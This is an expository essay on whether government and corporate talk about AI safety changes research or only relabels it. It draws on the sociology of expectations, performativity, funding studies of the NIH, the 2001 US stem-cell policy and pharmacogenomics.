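# How official and corporate talk about AI safety affects the research that is done

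## How statements about the future can change research

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name alone does not show whether the institute's scientists now study anything different.

AI safety is research aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies talk about it in speeches, mission statements, pledges, calls for funding proposals and agreements with one another. Rhetoric here means public language meant to persuade, whether or not it is sincere. Research practice means the projects that researchers and laboratories fund, the people they hire, the computing power they assign, and the questions and methods they choose. A change in rhetoric may alter research practice, or only what people call the work they were already doing. Sociologists have argued over this difference since the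 early 1990s, mostly with examples from chemistry, medicine and energy, and their concepts apply fairly well to AI.

Much of the argument concerns framing, which means presenting an issue as a particular kind of problem. When an official calls AI risk a "safety" problem, people think of engineers testing a product before release. The word "security" suggests attackers and intelligence agencies, and "ethics" suggests discrimination and people trained in philosophy or law. Each frame makes different experts seem relevant, and those experts may then expect a share of the budget.

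### A field with disputed borders

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls the broadest and simplest definition of AI safety the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. The definition covers attempts to make models robust against inputs designed to fool them, studies of the computations inside a model, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. It also covers work on biased algorithms, privacy breaches, misinformation and the concentration of power in private hands.

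Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, yet many do not use the word that way. The two philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines how they apply the word in practice. They find that researchers and organisations depart from the broad definition in two ways, often describing the goal of AI safety in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems and increasingly treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. Both habits push work on bias or privacy to the margin, along with the fairness and accountability research community that produces much of it.

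Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad definition because they think people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Their argument is about what the term ought to mean, so it cannot settle what a ministry or a company means by it. Funders who believe that catastrophic risks are neglected also have a reason to resist the broad definition, because it would allow a budget for AI safety to grow every year without adding a single project on those risks.

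Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline affect what researchers read, whom they collaborate with and who is heard as an expert in political debate, and these effects grow once journals, departments and funding bodies adopt the boundaries. The dispute over what counts as AI safety also makes it harder to trace the influence of rhetoric on research. If a group described its subject as privacy in 2020 and as AI safety in 2024, it may have changed its questions, or the definition of AI safety may have widened to include the same work.

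### From a name to an obligation

AI safety is an umbrella term, a broad label that groups different lines of research and ties them to a public goal. Nanotechnology is the most famous earlier example, but a classic account of how such terms work is Harro van Lente and Arie Rip's 1998 study of the rise of membrane technology.

The sociology of expectations examines how statements about a technology's future affect present decisions about money, alliances and research. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the approach as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. On this view, whether a forecast will come true matters less than what people do with it today. The field's best-known introduction is an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The linguist Nerlich (2017), in *Promises,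 promises, promises*, quotes the literature's central claim that expectations attract allies, define roles and help to build "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

In engineering, a membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and blocks others. One kind removes salt from seawater, and another cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. The people who make and use membranes work in quite different fields.

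Van Lente and Rip's sequence starts with a name. Once people speak of "membrane technology", a policy paper can group a polymer chemist with a desalination engineer, although neither has changed how they work. People can then make promises about membrane technology as a whole, where before they could make them only about particular devices. Van Lente and Rip call the result a "rhetorical space", in which somebody can speak on behalf of membrane technology, ask for a programme in its name or warn that the country is falling behind, even while there is hardly a community of membrane technologists.

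People then position themselves in relation to one another. Managers who hear both a ministry and a competitor talk about the field have to decide where their company stands. They might set up a small group to avoid missing out. A university department might present its existing polymer work as membrane research. Even staying out has become a decision that somebody may have to defend to a board. Everyone reacts to what they think the others expect, whether or not they believe the promises themselves. These moves produce a shared agenda, a list of problems that people in the field accept as the ones to work on.

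Van Lente's earlier doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), is the better source for the last step, in which promises become requirements. He made this his central claim and traced it at three levels: a research project at the company Akzo, membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. If researchers say that a material will soon do a certain job, and a funder or customer makes plans on that basis, the researchers become obliged to deliver it. When results fall short, they must explain themselves or revise the promise, and the cycle begins again. Van Lente found that expectations at Akzo shaped the research agenda and also protected the project.

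*The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) describes how farm leaders, plant breeders and civil servants promised after the Second World War that hybrid maize would modernise French agriculture. The government planned to increase the area under maize from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares between 1948 and 1952, and the yield from 15 to 20 quintals (1.5 to 2 tonnes) per hectare. The Marshall Plan paid for hybrid seed from the United States, and the French agricultural research institute then bred new varieties from French stock to suit French soils and climate. The content of research did change, but the promise is unlikely to be the only cause, because France also had a backward farm sector to rebuild and American aid to help rebuild it.

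Van Lente and Rip also used index counts from *Chemical Abstracts*, a long-running guide to the world's chemical literature. A historian can use such counts to see when a term spread, and whether it spread before or after the big promises. The counts can also provide evidence against the theory if promoters announce a new field and hardly any papers appear under its name, which would mean the rhetorical space has stayed empty.

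Counting the papers under a subject heading cannot establish that the work has changed. A chemist who once published on desalination may later publish the same sort of experiment under "membranes", which adds one to the total for membranes. Indexers can also raise the total by changing how they assign headings. Almost any heading grows when chemists publish more papers of every kind, so a heading's share of the literature is more informative than its raw count. To find out whether the work has changed, somebody has to read the papers, or at least check whether the older and narrower terms declined as the new one rose.

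### Statements that act

Sociologists of expectations often call promises "performative", a word that originally had a narrower meaning. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin introduced it in the 1950s for utterances that carry out an act instead of reporting one. Nerlich's example is "I promise to feed the cat". Unlike "The cat sits on the mat", this is neither true nor false, because saying it in the right circumstances makes the promise. A stranger who walks into a wedding and pronounces the couple married has not married them, because the circumstances are wrong.

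Austin also distinguished the act a speaker performs in speaking from its further effects on listeners. When a minister with the proper authority announces an institute's new name, that act changes the name at once. Any change in the institute's research would be a further effect, which is not guaranteed.

The word "promise" is also ambiguous. Nerlich observes that a promise in ordinary speech creates an obligation, whereas sociologists of technology mostly use the word to mean potential, as in "a promising young scientist". Others can hold a company to its pledge of a sum of money, but a politician who speaks of the promise of AI has not committed to anything, though investors may still act on the speech.

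In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's idea to markets, arguing that economists help to shape the economy they describe. MacKenzie (2006) restates this thesis in *Is Economics Performative?*, and his main example is the formula for pricing options that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published in 1973. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on or before a fixed date. The formula calculates the price of that right from five inputs: the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate, and the share's volatility, meaning how much its price swings.

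The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year, and option prices there did not fit the formula especially well at first, but the fit improved. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the theory succeeded partly because traders used it, and not because it had discovered price patterns that already existed. If an option costs more than the formula implies, a trader can sell it, buy shares to offset the risk and expect to pocket the difference. When many traders do this, the price falls towards the formula's value. The markets also changed in ways that made the theory's assumptions more accurate. Economists had also helped to make derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on another asset) respectable again, and without that the exchange might not have existed.

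MacKenzie and Millo themselves insist that the effect had limits. The historian of economics Nicolas Brisset dates the success they set out to explain, that of the formula in Chicago, from 1973 to 1987. Prices moved away from the formula again after the stock market crash of October 1987. Performativity is therefore the capacity of a statement or model to help bring about what it describes, rather than bring it about alone.

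This differs from the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert K. Merton described in 1948. In his example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Merton's prophecy has to be false at the outset, and it comes true because people believe it. Neither condition applies to the option formula. A trader could use a printed table of theoretical prices without having any view on whether the theory was correct, and belief mattered even less once exchanges and firms had built the theory into their routines. Something similar can happen in a research agency, where a programme officer who privately thinks a new label is silly will still score proposals against it if it appears in the criteria.

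An option formula gives a number that anyone can compare with market prices. The comparison with research is loose in this respect, because a phrase like "safe and beneficial AI" describes no particular state of affairs, so no one can measure how closely research fits it. If the phrase has any influence, it must show up in who gets funding and what they do with it.

### Four ways that talk and work can be related

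What an organisation says it does can also differ for years from what it actually does, a gap known as decoupling. In 1977 the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why this is so common. Organisations adopt the offices, job titles and procedures that society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the daily work. When the official structure gets in the way of that work, managers loosen the connection between the two by keeping goals vague, leaving the details to professionals, avoiding close inspection and trusting that everyone is acting in good faith. In schools, one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, administrators take great care over teachers' certificates and the classification of pupils but seldom look into what happens in the classroom.

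Combined with the expectations literature, this gives four possible relations between talk and research. Suppose a university group studies how small changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition system misread it, and a government announces a large fund for AI safety.

Redirection means that researchers work on different questions from those they would otherwise have studied. The group might, for example, drop the photographs and begin to study whether language models mislead the people who test them. Because research topics drift in any case, this counts as redirection only if the group would not have made the move without the fund. Redirection can also happen in a field where no individual changes course. If the fund pays for twenty new doctoral students on one topic and none on another, the mix of work shifts while every established professor carries on as before.

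Relabelling means that the group continues its work on photographs but writes "AI safety" in the first line of the grant application. This is not necessarily dishonest, since a system that misreads photographs may well be unsafe. Relabelling can still affect research, because a successful application lets the group do more of the same work.

In a case of decoupling, the university would open a centre for AI safety with a director, an advisory board and a yearly lecture, but little or no research on the subject would take place there. Relabelling gives an existing activity a new and possibly accurate description, whereas a decoupled organisation claims an activity that it does not carry out, or carries out on a much smaller scale than it implies.

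The remaining possibility is that the research influenced the talk. Perhaps the group had moved to language models two years before, for scientific reasons, and the officials who designed the fund took their vocabulary from its papers. Outsiders would find this very hard to tell from redirection, because in both cases the speeches and the research end up matching. The order of events helps, but it is not conclusive, since researchers can also move early because they expect a fund.

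Actual cases mix changes in research with changes in how it is described. A new fund may redirect young researchers who have yet to choose a subject, but lead their supervisors only to relabel their existing work. A company can have a productive safety team and still claim a greater commitment to safety than the team's budget supports.

### Promises that failed

Most of the classic studies of expectations start with a field that exists, find that bold promises came before its growth, and conclude that the promises helped to cause it. This weakens their evidence, because it leaves out the many fields that attracted bold promises and were then forgotten. Promoters may also talk most about technologies that already show signs of working, in which case early technical progress could explain both the promises and the growth.

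Brown and Michael, who belong to this tradition, note the further problem that people tend to redefine their past expectations to match what happened. They also warn that a representation of the future is different from its actual effects, and their colleagues have not always kept the two separate.

The best evidence that promises themselves can move money and people comes from promises that failed, because the technology's eventual success cannot explain the movement if the technology never arrived. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, new methods of genetic modification seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs. A leading British company foresaw clinical trials in 1996. Ten years later, the surgeons, researchers and officials whom Brown and Michael interviewed described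 those hopes as naive. Once researchers had overcome the first kind of rejection, they encountered others.

The expectation of whole-organ transplants came to nothing, but by then it had influenced both funding and the membership of the public body that oversaw the field. One researcher recalled that "a lot of money went in", partly because a large pharmaceutical company saw a market for drugs that suppress the immune system. According to a government regulator, the oversight body included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist or neurosurgeon, because everyone had expected whole organs. The regulator said of the surgeon, "he is there because it's about whole organs". This left the body without a specialist to judge work on animal cells for treating the nervous system, which was also under discussion.

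This is good evidence of an effect, though it comes from a small set of interviews in which people reconstructed events from a decade earlier. It also doesn't rule out every other explanation, since real progress in genetic modification could have attracted investment without any talk of imminent trials. The regulator's remark supports a narrower and therefore more convincing claim, because a specific expectation about whole organs matches a specific choice of members.

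Other failures and disappointments suggest the same. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, conclude that the excitement over hydrogen and fuel cells set off a real innovation race as well as a rhetorical one. They argue that inflated hopes can end a waiting game, in which each firm holds back until another moves. Geels and Smit (2000), in *Failed technology futures*, reviewed past predictions of how information technology would affect traffic and transport. They regard the shift from sweeping promises to sober assessments as inherent in technological development, because the early images serve a purpose. On that reading, an exaggerated forecast may raise support even though it is a poor guide to the future.

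Some people are more open to persuasion than others. Brown and Michael borrow from MacKenzie the idea of a "certainty trough", in which people who use a piece of knowledge without producing it are the most confident in it. They sit between the producers, who know how uncertain it is, and outside critics, who doubt it for their own reasons. Scientists who are raising money can move in and out of the confident role. If the pattern holds in AI, public promises should influence officials and investors more than the researchers who run the experiments, and would affect research mainly through budgets.

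*Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, Galanos's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, combines documents from two earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI in Britain, 1960 to 1975 and 1980 to 1990, with interviews of 25 British specialists from 2017 to 2019. Galanos interprets the shifting definition of AI partly as a response to the availability of funding. On this reading, funding affects how people use the name of the whole field, and not only the safety label. Galanos also argues that when one group loses interest, the hype tends to move to another, sometimes after researchers have renamed the same technical operations, contrary to the common view that enthusiasm rises and then dies.

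## How an effect of rhetoric on research can be measured

A laboratory that renames its old work can leave nearly the same records as one that takes up new work, because both start using the new name at about the same time. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the date the official or corporate language changed, a way to judge what researchers study without relying on the label, a comparison group, and figures from the years before the change.

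Dating a change in rhetoric can be hard. A ministry may publish a call for proposals in March, but the minister may have used its key phrase in a speech the previous autumn, and officials may have tried it out on leading professors a year before that. An investigator who uses March as the starting date will mistake the early responses for a trend that was already under way. The effect is easiest to measure when researchers did not expect the change.

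To judge content, the investigator can delete the programme name and words such as "safety" from each project description, then ask two specialists, working separately, to classify each project by its question and methods. The specialists should not know the year of each project, because expecting growth may bias their classifications. They can use a broad or narrow definition of AI safety, but they have to apply the same one throughout. A privacy project counts under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer but may not count under a narrower one, so switching from the narrow definition to the broad one for later projects would make safety research appear to grow even if it had not.

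Research topics also change for reasons unrelated to speeches. Researchers usually account for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change over the same period in a similar group that was not exposed. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. This cannot be observed directly, but it is more plausible if the two groups changed at similar rates for several years beforehand. If the exposed group was already growing faster, the estimated effect of the event will include growth from a trend that began earlier.

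### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, a funding agency awards 100 grants a year in computer science and starts using the word "safety" in its calls for proposals. A second agency awards 100 grants a year in a neighbouring field and does not change the wording of its calls.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants labelled "safety" | 10 | 30 | +20 |
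| Grants with safety content, judged by readers blind to the label | 14 | 18 | +4 |
| Grants with safety content in the comparison field | 12 | 15 | +3 |

Counting labels overstates how much the new language changed research. The number of grants labelled as safety work rose from 10 to 30, but the number in which blind readers found safety content rose only from 14 to 18. At least 12 of the 30 labelled grants therefore have no safety content. Before the change, at least 4 grants had safety content but no label, so part of the rise in labels may come from researchers who began to label their work accurately.

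The comparison field gained 3 safety grants without any new language, which suggests that interest was growing anyway. Subtracting that growth from the gain of 4 in the field with the new language gives (18 − 14) − (15 − 12) = 1. On this evidence, the new language added one grant in a hundred.

Even that one grant may be due to chance. If each year's grants are like random draws from a larger pool of possible projects, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 grants in either direction. Reducing that margin to one grant per hundred would take nearly 20,000 grants in each field in each year. Small effects of rhetoric are therefore very hard to detect in a field the size of AI safety, and failing to find one is weak evidence that it does not exist.

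The comparison could also underestimate the effect of the new language, because researchers in the neighbouring field may have read the first agency's calls and adjusted their own plans. If 2 of their 3 additional grants came about this way, the background growth was only 1 grant, and the new language added 3 grants in the first field instead of 1.

### Records of money, people and work

Grant texts are plentiful and carry dates, but applicants write them to persuade, and they describe intentions. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) compared such intentions with results. They used software to sort 26,510 project descriptions from the European Union and the United States into five kinds of health research, from basic biology to health policy. Projects in the EU's collaborative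 health programme for 2008 to 2014 were spread fairly evenly across the five kinds, except that a low share concerned risk factors in the population. In the programme that followed, more than a third of projects concerned health management and policy, and fewer than 5 percent were basic biomedical research. Over the same period, the EU's grants for scientists' own ideas remained more than 80 percent basic biomedical.

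The projects' papers changed less than their descriptions had, and basic biomedical research remained central in them. Applicants may have changed their proposals more than their experiments. Basic biologists may also publish more papers per project, which would keep their share of the papers high even if the mix of projects had changed.

Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues also tested their classification. One researcher picked 250 papers as clear examples of the five kinds, and a second sorted them blind and disagreed on only two. The software's labels matched the experts' labels on 82 percent of a sample of project descriptions. That is accurate enough to detect the large shift they found, but an error rate of nearly one in five could easily hide the 4-grant change in the invented example.

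Budgets are better evidence than speeches because they show what an organisation was willing to give up for a purpose. But a headline sum may include money that was already announced, and one sum may cover five years while another covers only one. Accountants also sort spending by programme name, so moving an old project into a new programme increases that programme's budget.

Job advertisements show which skills an employer wants, often months before any research appears. But employers do not fill every post, and a new job title can describe the same duties as an old one. Moves between employers are better evidence because people risk part of their careers by moving, but people seldom explain on a public profile why they left.

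Published papers show the content of research in the most detail, but they appear late and companies can withhold them. A fall in the number of safety papers from a company could therefore mean less research or more secrecy. The share of computing power that safety research receives is another measure of priority, since teams compete for the same expensive chips. However, outsiders rarely see how a company divides its chips, and one experiment may serve both safety and the next product.

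None of these records shows why a researcher chose one question over another. Interviews can, although people tend to give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time, as Brown and Michael found with past expectations. Case studies can compare interviews with funding records. Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, in *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, compared two groups of Danish biomedical researchers whose funding environments differed sharply. An observer can also stay in a laboratory and watch people make decisions, as social scientists have done in one that made nanomaterials. This is only possible in a few places, and the observer's questions may change the decisions.

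### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The most detailed estimate of how far researchers will change their subject for money comes from American medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets scientists propose almost anything in its open competitions. It also issues targeted calls, known as requests for applications, which reserve money for a stated subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers, in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, puts the usual sum at $2 million to $3 million per call.

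Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how scientists weigh funding against the difficulty of changing research direction. The data cover 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call the scientist could have applied to. Scientists applied in only about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairings.

To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's existing work, Myers compared its text with the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm built to find related articles in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. For two documents *a* and *b*, the score adds up a contribution from every topic *j*:

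Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

The term λ rises with how often the topic occurs in document *x*, and *f* is the topic's frequency in the whole literature. Two documents therefore score high when the same rare topics occur often in both. All else equal, a shared topic found once in 10,000 cases adds a hundred times as much to the score as one found once in 100.

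This measure is much better than counting labels because it does not depend on a programme's name. It still depends on wording, so a scientist who copies a fashionable and unusual term from the call into a proposal will raise the score without changing the experiment. A study of AI safety would therefore need to check such scores against blind reading.

A larger prize attracts more scientists, which lowers each one's chance of winning. To account for this, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of entering and added up the predictions to estimate how many rivals each scientist would expect. Myers then estimated how strongly money and similarity attracted scientists, holding the expected number of rivals constant. In one version of the model, an increase of one standard deviation (a common unit for how widely a quantity varies) in the money on offer raised the chance of entry by about 4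 in 10,000. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised it by more than 17 in 10,000.

The main result, which follows from this ratio, is that expected NIH funding would have to increase fourfold for a scientist to accept a next project one standard deviation further from past work. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine tested in the same animals would be a close next project, and another monkey vaccine, against a simian relative of HIV, would be an average one. The team would need the fourfold increase to choose the average project over the dengue vaccine. In *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) lectures on the published paper and gives the elasticity as about 0.1, which means that 10 percent more expected funding changes similarity by roughly 1 percent.

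*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call for applications affected a scientist's chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A call thus mostly recruits people who already do similar work.

Winning a grant changed what scientists studied. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners' later papers were closer to the subject of the call. Myers described this shift as temporary, fading after four to five years, but in the 2024 lecture on the published paper called the changes of direction persistent. Myers also reported in the lecture that targeted grants yielded at least as many papers as open ones.

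The estimate applies to biomedical scientists with a record of publications, in a field where one piece of equipment can cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who needs mainly a computer and some months of reading may be able to move at lower cost. The study also provides little evidence about students who have yet to choose a field. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds. If scientists avoid those subjects for reasons other than the cost of moving, the estimate will overstate that cost.

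The most serious limit for a study of rhetoric is that each call combines a description of desirable research with money. The NIH also publishes announcements that invite certain kinds of research without reserving funds for them, and these are much closer to words alone. Myers excluded them because their format varies too widely, so the study cannot show whether they change what researchers work on.

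*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* comes a little closer to separating the two, with a difference-in-differences study of calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic more than comparable scientists who did not apply. But the study found no significant difference between applicants the foundation funded and those it rejected. Perhaps reading the call and planning a project for it was enough to change the direction of their research. It is just as possible that the applicants were already heading that way, and matching them with similar non-applicants cannot entirely rule this out.

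In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen studied 10,475 holders of grants in physics, engineering and bioscience in Britain. They used statistical matching to compare people who won money for a theme the funder had chosen with people who had proposed their own aims. Holders of thematic grants changed their interests slightly more, but both groups tended to drift back when the money ran out. Myers's two accounts disagree on this point, so it remains unclear how long targeted money keeps scientists on a new subject.

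A survey of American professors suggests that grants affect research more through who receives them than by changing what recipients do. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked each professor how an imaginary grant of random size and length would change their research strategy, for example by leading them to riskier projects. Realistic differences in size or length, of 15 to 30 percent, changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. The grants were hypothetical and had no required topic, so the result doesn't directly show how researchers respond to calls for work on a set topic, but it fits the idea that a funder changes a field mainly by attracting different people.

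### Stem cells after August 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The cells came from embryos, and American politicians argued over whether taxpayers should pay for the work. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing cell lines (self-renewing cultures, each grown from one embryo), but not the creation or study of new ones. The federal restrictions did not apply to private or state money.

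Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the new policy. They counted how many papers from the United States and from other countries cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. The American share could have fallen simply because science was growing elsewhere, so they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field also emerged from American laboratories in 1998 and excited biologists about as much, but it faced no new policy.

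Furman and colleagues used RNA interference as their main comparison because it required different methods, so few scientists who gave up on human embryonic stem cells could switch to it. Those scientists could easily switch to mouse cells instead. If the main comparison had been research on adult or animal stem cells, the policy would therefore have increased research in the comparison group while reducing it in the exposed group.

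American follow-up work was 51 percent lower relative to research abroad in 2001, and 59 percent lower in 2002 and 2003, after allowing for the pattern in RNA interference. The gap narrowed to 29 percent for 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The average shortfall was about 46 percent at universities outside the top 25 and 33 percent at those in the top 25. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell behind only in 2001. Furman and colleagues conclude that well-placed scientists worked around the restrictions by finding private donors or partners in more permissive countries.

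American and foreign citations to the stem-cell papers ran at similar levels from 1998 to 2000, which supports the design, although three years is a short history. Citations measure the content of research only indirectly. They can be used to track work that builds on known papers, but not a scientist's move into an unrelated line of research, and the method would fail if Americans had stopped citing stem-cell papers to avoid funders' attention. When adult and animal stem cells were used as the comparison, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. That fits the worry about scientists switching, but it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of comparison.

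The August announcement contained both a public statement about embryos and a binding rule about money, and the design cannot separate their effects. Interviews suggest that the rule was the cause. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I'm limiting my effort in this field", and complained about the time it took. Under the rule, human embryonic work outside the federal limits needed private money, a separate laboratory and its own staff and equipment, which a speech alone would not have required.

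The fall in 2001 is more interesting for a study of rhetoric because the new rule can hardly explain it. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published that year came from work begun before August. Uncertainty after the 2000 election is a more likely cause, because scientists who had expected federal support under President Clinton no longer knew whether it would come. The NIH had invited proposals in 2000 and planned to judge them in March 2001, but the new administration put them on hold.

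Although Bush's policy provided the first federal funding for research on these cells, many scientists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more. Expectations may therefore have changed research before the rule did, much as sociologists of expectations would predict. But the hold on proposals was itself an official act, and Furman and colleagues leave open how much of the decline came from uncertainty and how much from the policy.

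### Praise in grant applications

Scientists use rhetoric too, and their grant applications have become steadily more promotional. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Successful National Institutes of Health Grant Applications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) covers about 900,000 abstracts from 1985 to 2020. Of 139 promotional adjectives, such as "novel" and "innovative", 130 became more common. All the abstracts came from funded applications, so the data cannot show whether the adjectives helped applicants get funding.

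*Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng et al., 2024) examines both funded and rejected applications to the NIH, the US National Science Foundation and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. Applications with a higher share of promotional words were up to twice as likely to be funded. They also tended to be more innovative, and the papers that followed tended to receive more citations.

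Those last two findings make the first hard to interpret. Reviewers may respond to the adjectives, or scientists with better ideas may describe them more warmly, in which case the applications would have done well without the adjectives. A funder could test this by giving some reviewers a proposal with the praise and others the same proposal without it. Even a clear result would show only whether praise affects who gets funded, since an applicant who adds "groundbreaking" to a plan for an experiment on mice still intends to do the same experiment. Rhetoric of this kind can change the mix of research if it helps some subjects more than others, but to find out, an investigator would have to compare the content of the winning projects with that of the projects they displaced.

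### When everything changes at once

Public language seldom changes on its own. A government that starts to talk about AI safety may set up a fund in the same month and propose a law in the next, often because a new model has alarmed people. Researchers see the model too, and some would have changed their plans even if politicians had said nothing. Disease research is complicated in similar ways. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* lists public health priorities, local capacity and the supply of reagents (the chemicals that experiments need) among the influences on scientists' choices. An outbreak could change all of these as well as what officials say.

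Difference-in-differences can remove a trend that both groups share, but it cannot separate the effects of changes that reach the exposed group at the same time. If that group received a new name, a larger budget and a legal duty on the same day, the method estimates their combined effect. Adding more grants to the data makes that estimate more precise but does not show how much each change contributed.

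Officials also choose their words in response to research. Myers describes how members of the US Congress ask the NIH to study particular diseases, and lobbying for those diseases tends to be heavier where scientific opportunities are better. A subject with good prospects may then attract both politicians' attention and scientists' effort. If an investigator measures the change in research from the date of the politicians' request, the request will appear to have caused work that the same prospects would have encouraged anyway.

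The most useful cases are those in which rhetoric changes but resources and legal powers do not, or the reverse. An agency might rename a programme and keep its budget, staff and legal powers, or cut the budget and keep the name. Two countries might adopt the same slogan when only one of them funds it. If research content changes after a change in words alone, rhetoric is a plausible cause, but if it changes only where money followed, the money is the better explanation. This comparison can miss an indirect effect of rhetoric, because the slogan may have helped to win the money. To trace that effect, an investigator needs the drafts, minutes and budget requests that show what officials said to one another before they agreed to the funding.

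When rhetoric and other possible causes change together, the details of the change can still help show whether the rhetoric had an effect, as they did with the transplant surgeon on the oversight body that Brown and Michael studied. In AI, a pledge that names a topic, an amount of computing power and a deadline allows the same sort of check, because an outsider can ask whether work on that topic received that amount by that date. A promise to "take safety seriously" fits almost any later event, so later events can't be good evidence that the promise had an effect.

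## Human genetics: promised medicines and a budget for ethics

Pharmacogenetics is the study of how a person's genes affect their response to medicines. Some people break down a standard dose so quickly that it does not help them, and others so slowly that it may harm them. If a genetic test could tell these patients apart, doctors could match the drug or dose to each one. Friedrich Vogel coined the word in 1959, but the field grew slowly for decades because researchers mostly found the relevant genes by chance. According to the sociologist Hedgecoe, in *The Politics of Personalised Medicine*, the drug industry became intensely interested only around 1997. Even in 2003 there was little or no working technology on the market, so any effect on research before then came from what people expected of the field.

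### A new name and two plans

In 1997 the genomics company Genset and the drug company Abbott announced an alliance, and the new word "pharmacogenomics" came with it. Tutton and Jamie, in *Personalized Medicine in Context*, summarise Hedgecoe's argument that the word described an area of research that was already forty years old, and helped it win support and investment by linking it to the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence all human DNA. That would make it partly a case of relabelling, but researchers had also gained databases of common genetic differences and chips that could detect them, which Vogel's generation did not have.

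The more popular term, "personalised medicine", also had an earlier meaning. Doctors had used it since the early 1950s for care that relied on clinical judgement about the individual patient, and many of these doctors were hostile to technology. In its new sense it mostly means sorting patients into smaller groups. Hedgecoe compares this to buying a small, medium or large T-shirt instead of having a suit made.

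The sums attached to these names are large but hard to interpret. One estimate from 1998 put genomics at 10 to 20 percent of the research budgets of big drug companies, or $4 billion to $8 billion a year. But genomics covers far more than matching drugs to patients, and Warner's *In Style, but... Out of Reach, Pt. 2* reported that pharmacogenomics took only a small part of the industry's $30 billion in annual spending. Companies had a reason to hold back, since they made much of their money from "blockbusters", single drugs sold to as many patients as possible. Roche, one of the most committed firms, claimed to spend about 5 percent of its research budget on pharmacogenetics. The British government set aside £4 million in 2003. Much later, two European Union programmes put over €3 billion into research grouped under "personalised medicine", according to *Contested futures* (Erikainen and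 Chan, 2019), though that total may include work that has little in common beyond the label.

*The Drugs Don't Work* (Hedgecoe and Martin, 2003) traces two competing visions of what the technology would be through research agendas, experimental technologies, the structure of the industry and debates about ethics. Hedgecoe's book describes a similar division, between people who wanted to avoid harmful drug reactions and people who wanted to discover the genetic basis of common diseases. The first aim calls for a test that doctors can use before they prescribe, often for a drug already on sale. The second leads towards new drugs for genetically defined groups of patients.

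Tutton and Jamie describe a study in which Smart and Martin interviewed industry leaders and examined firms' announced collaborations. Smart and Martin found that companies were strongly interested in using genetics to discover and develop new medicines, but faced obstacles to using it with medicines already on sale. A likely reason is that a test for an existing drug can reduce its sales. Exceptions included GlaxoSmithKline's HIV drug abacavir, and some specialist diagnostics firms saw a market in tests for older drugs.

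Hedgecoe found that the ethical debate also concentrated on questions raised by research, such as consent, DNA storage and access to the data. Doctors who had begun to use the tests had different worries, which commentators almost entirely left out.

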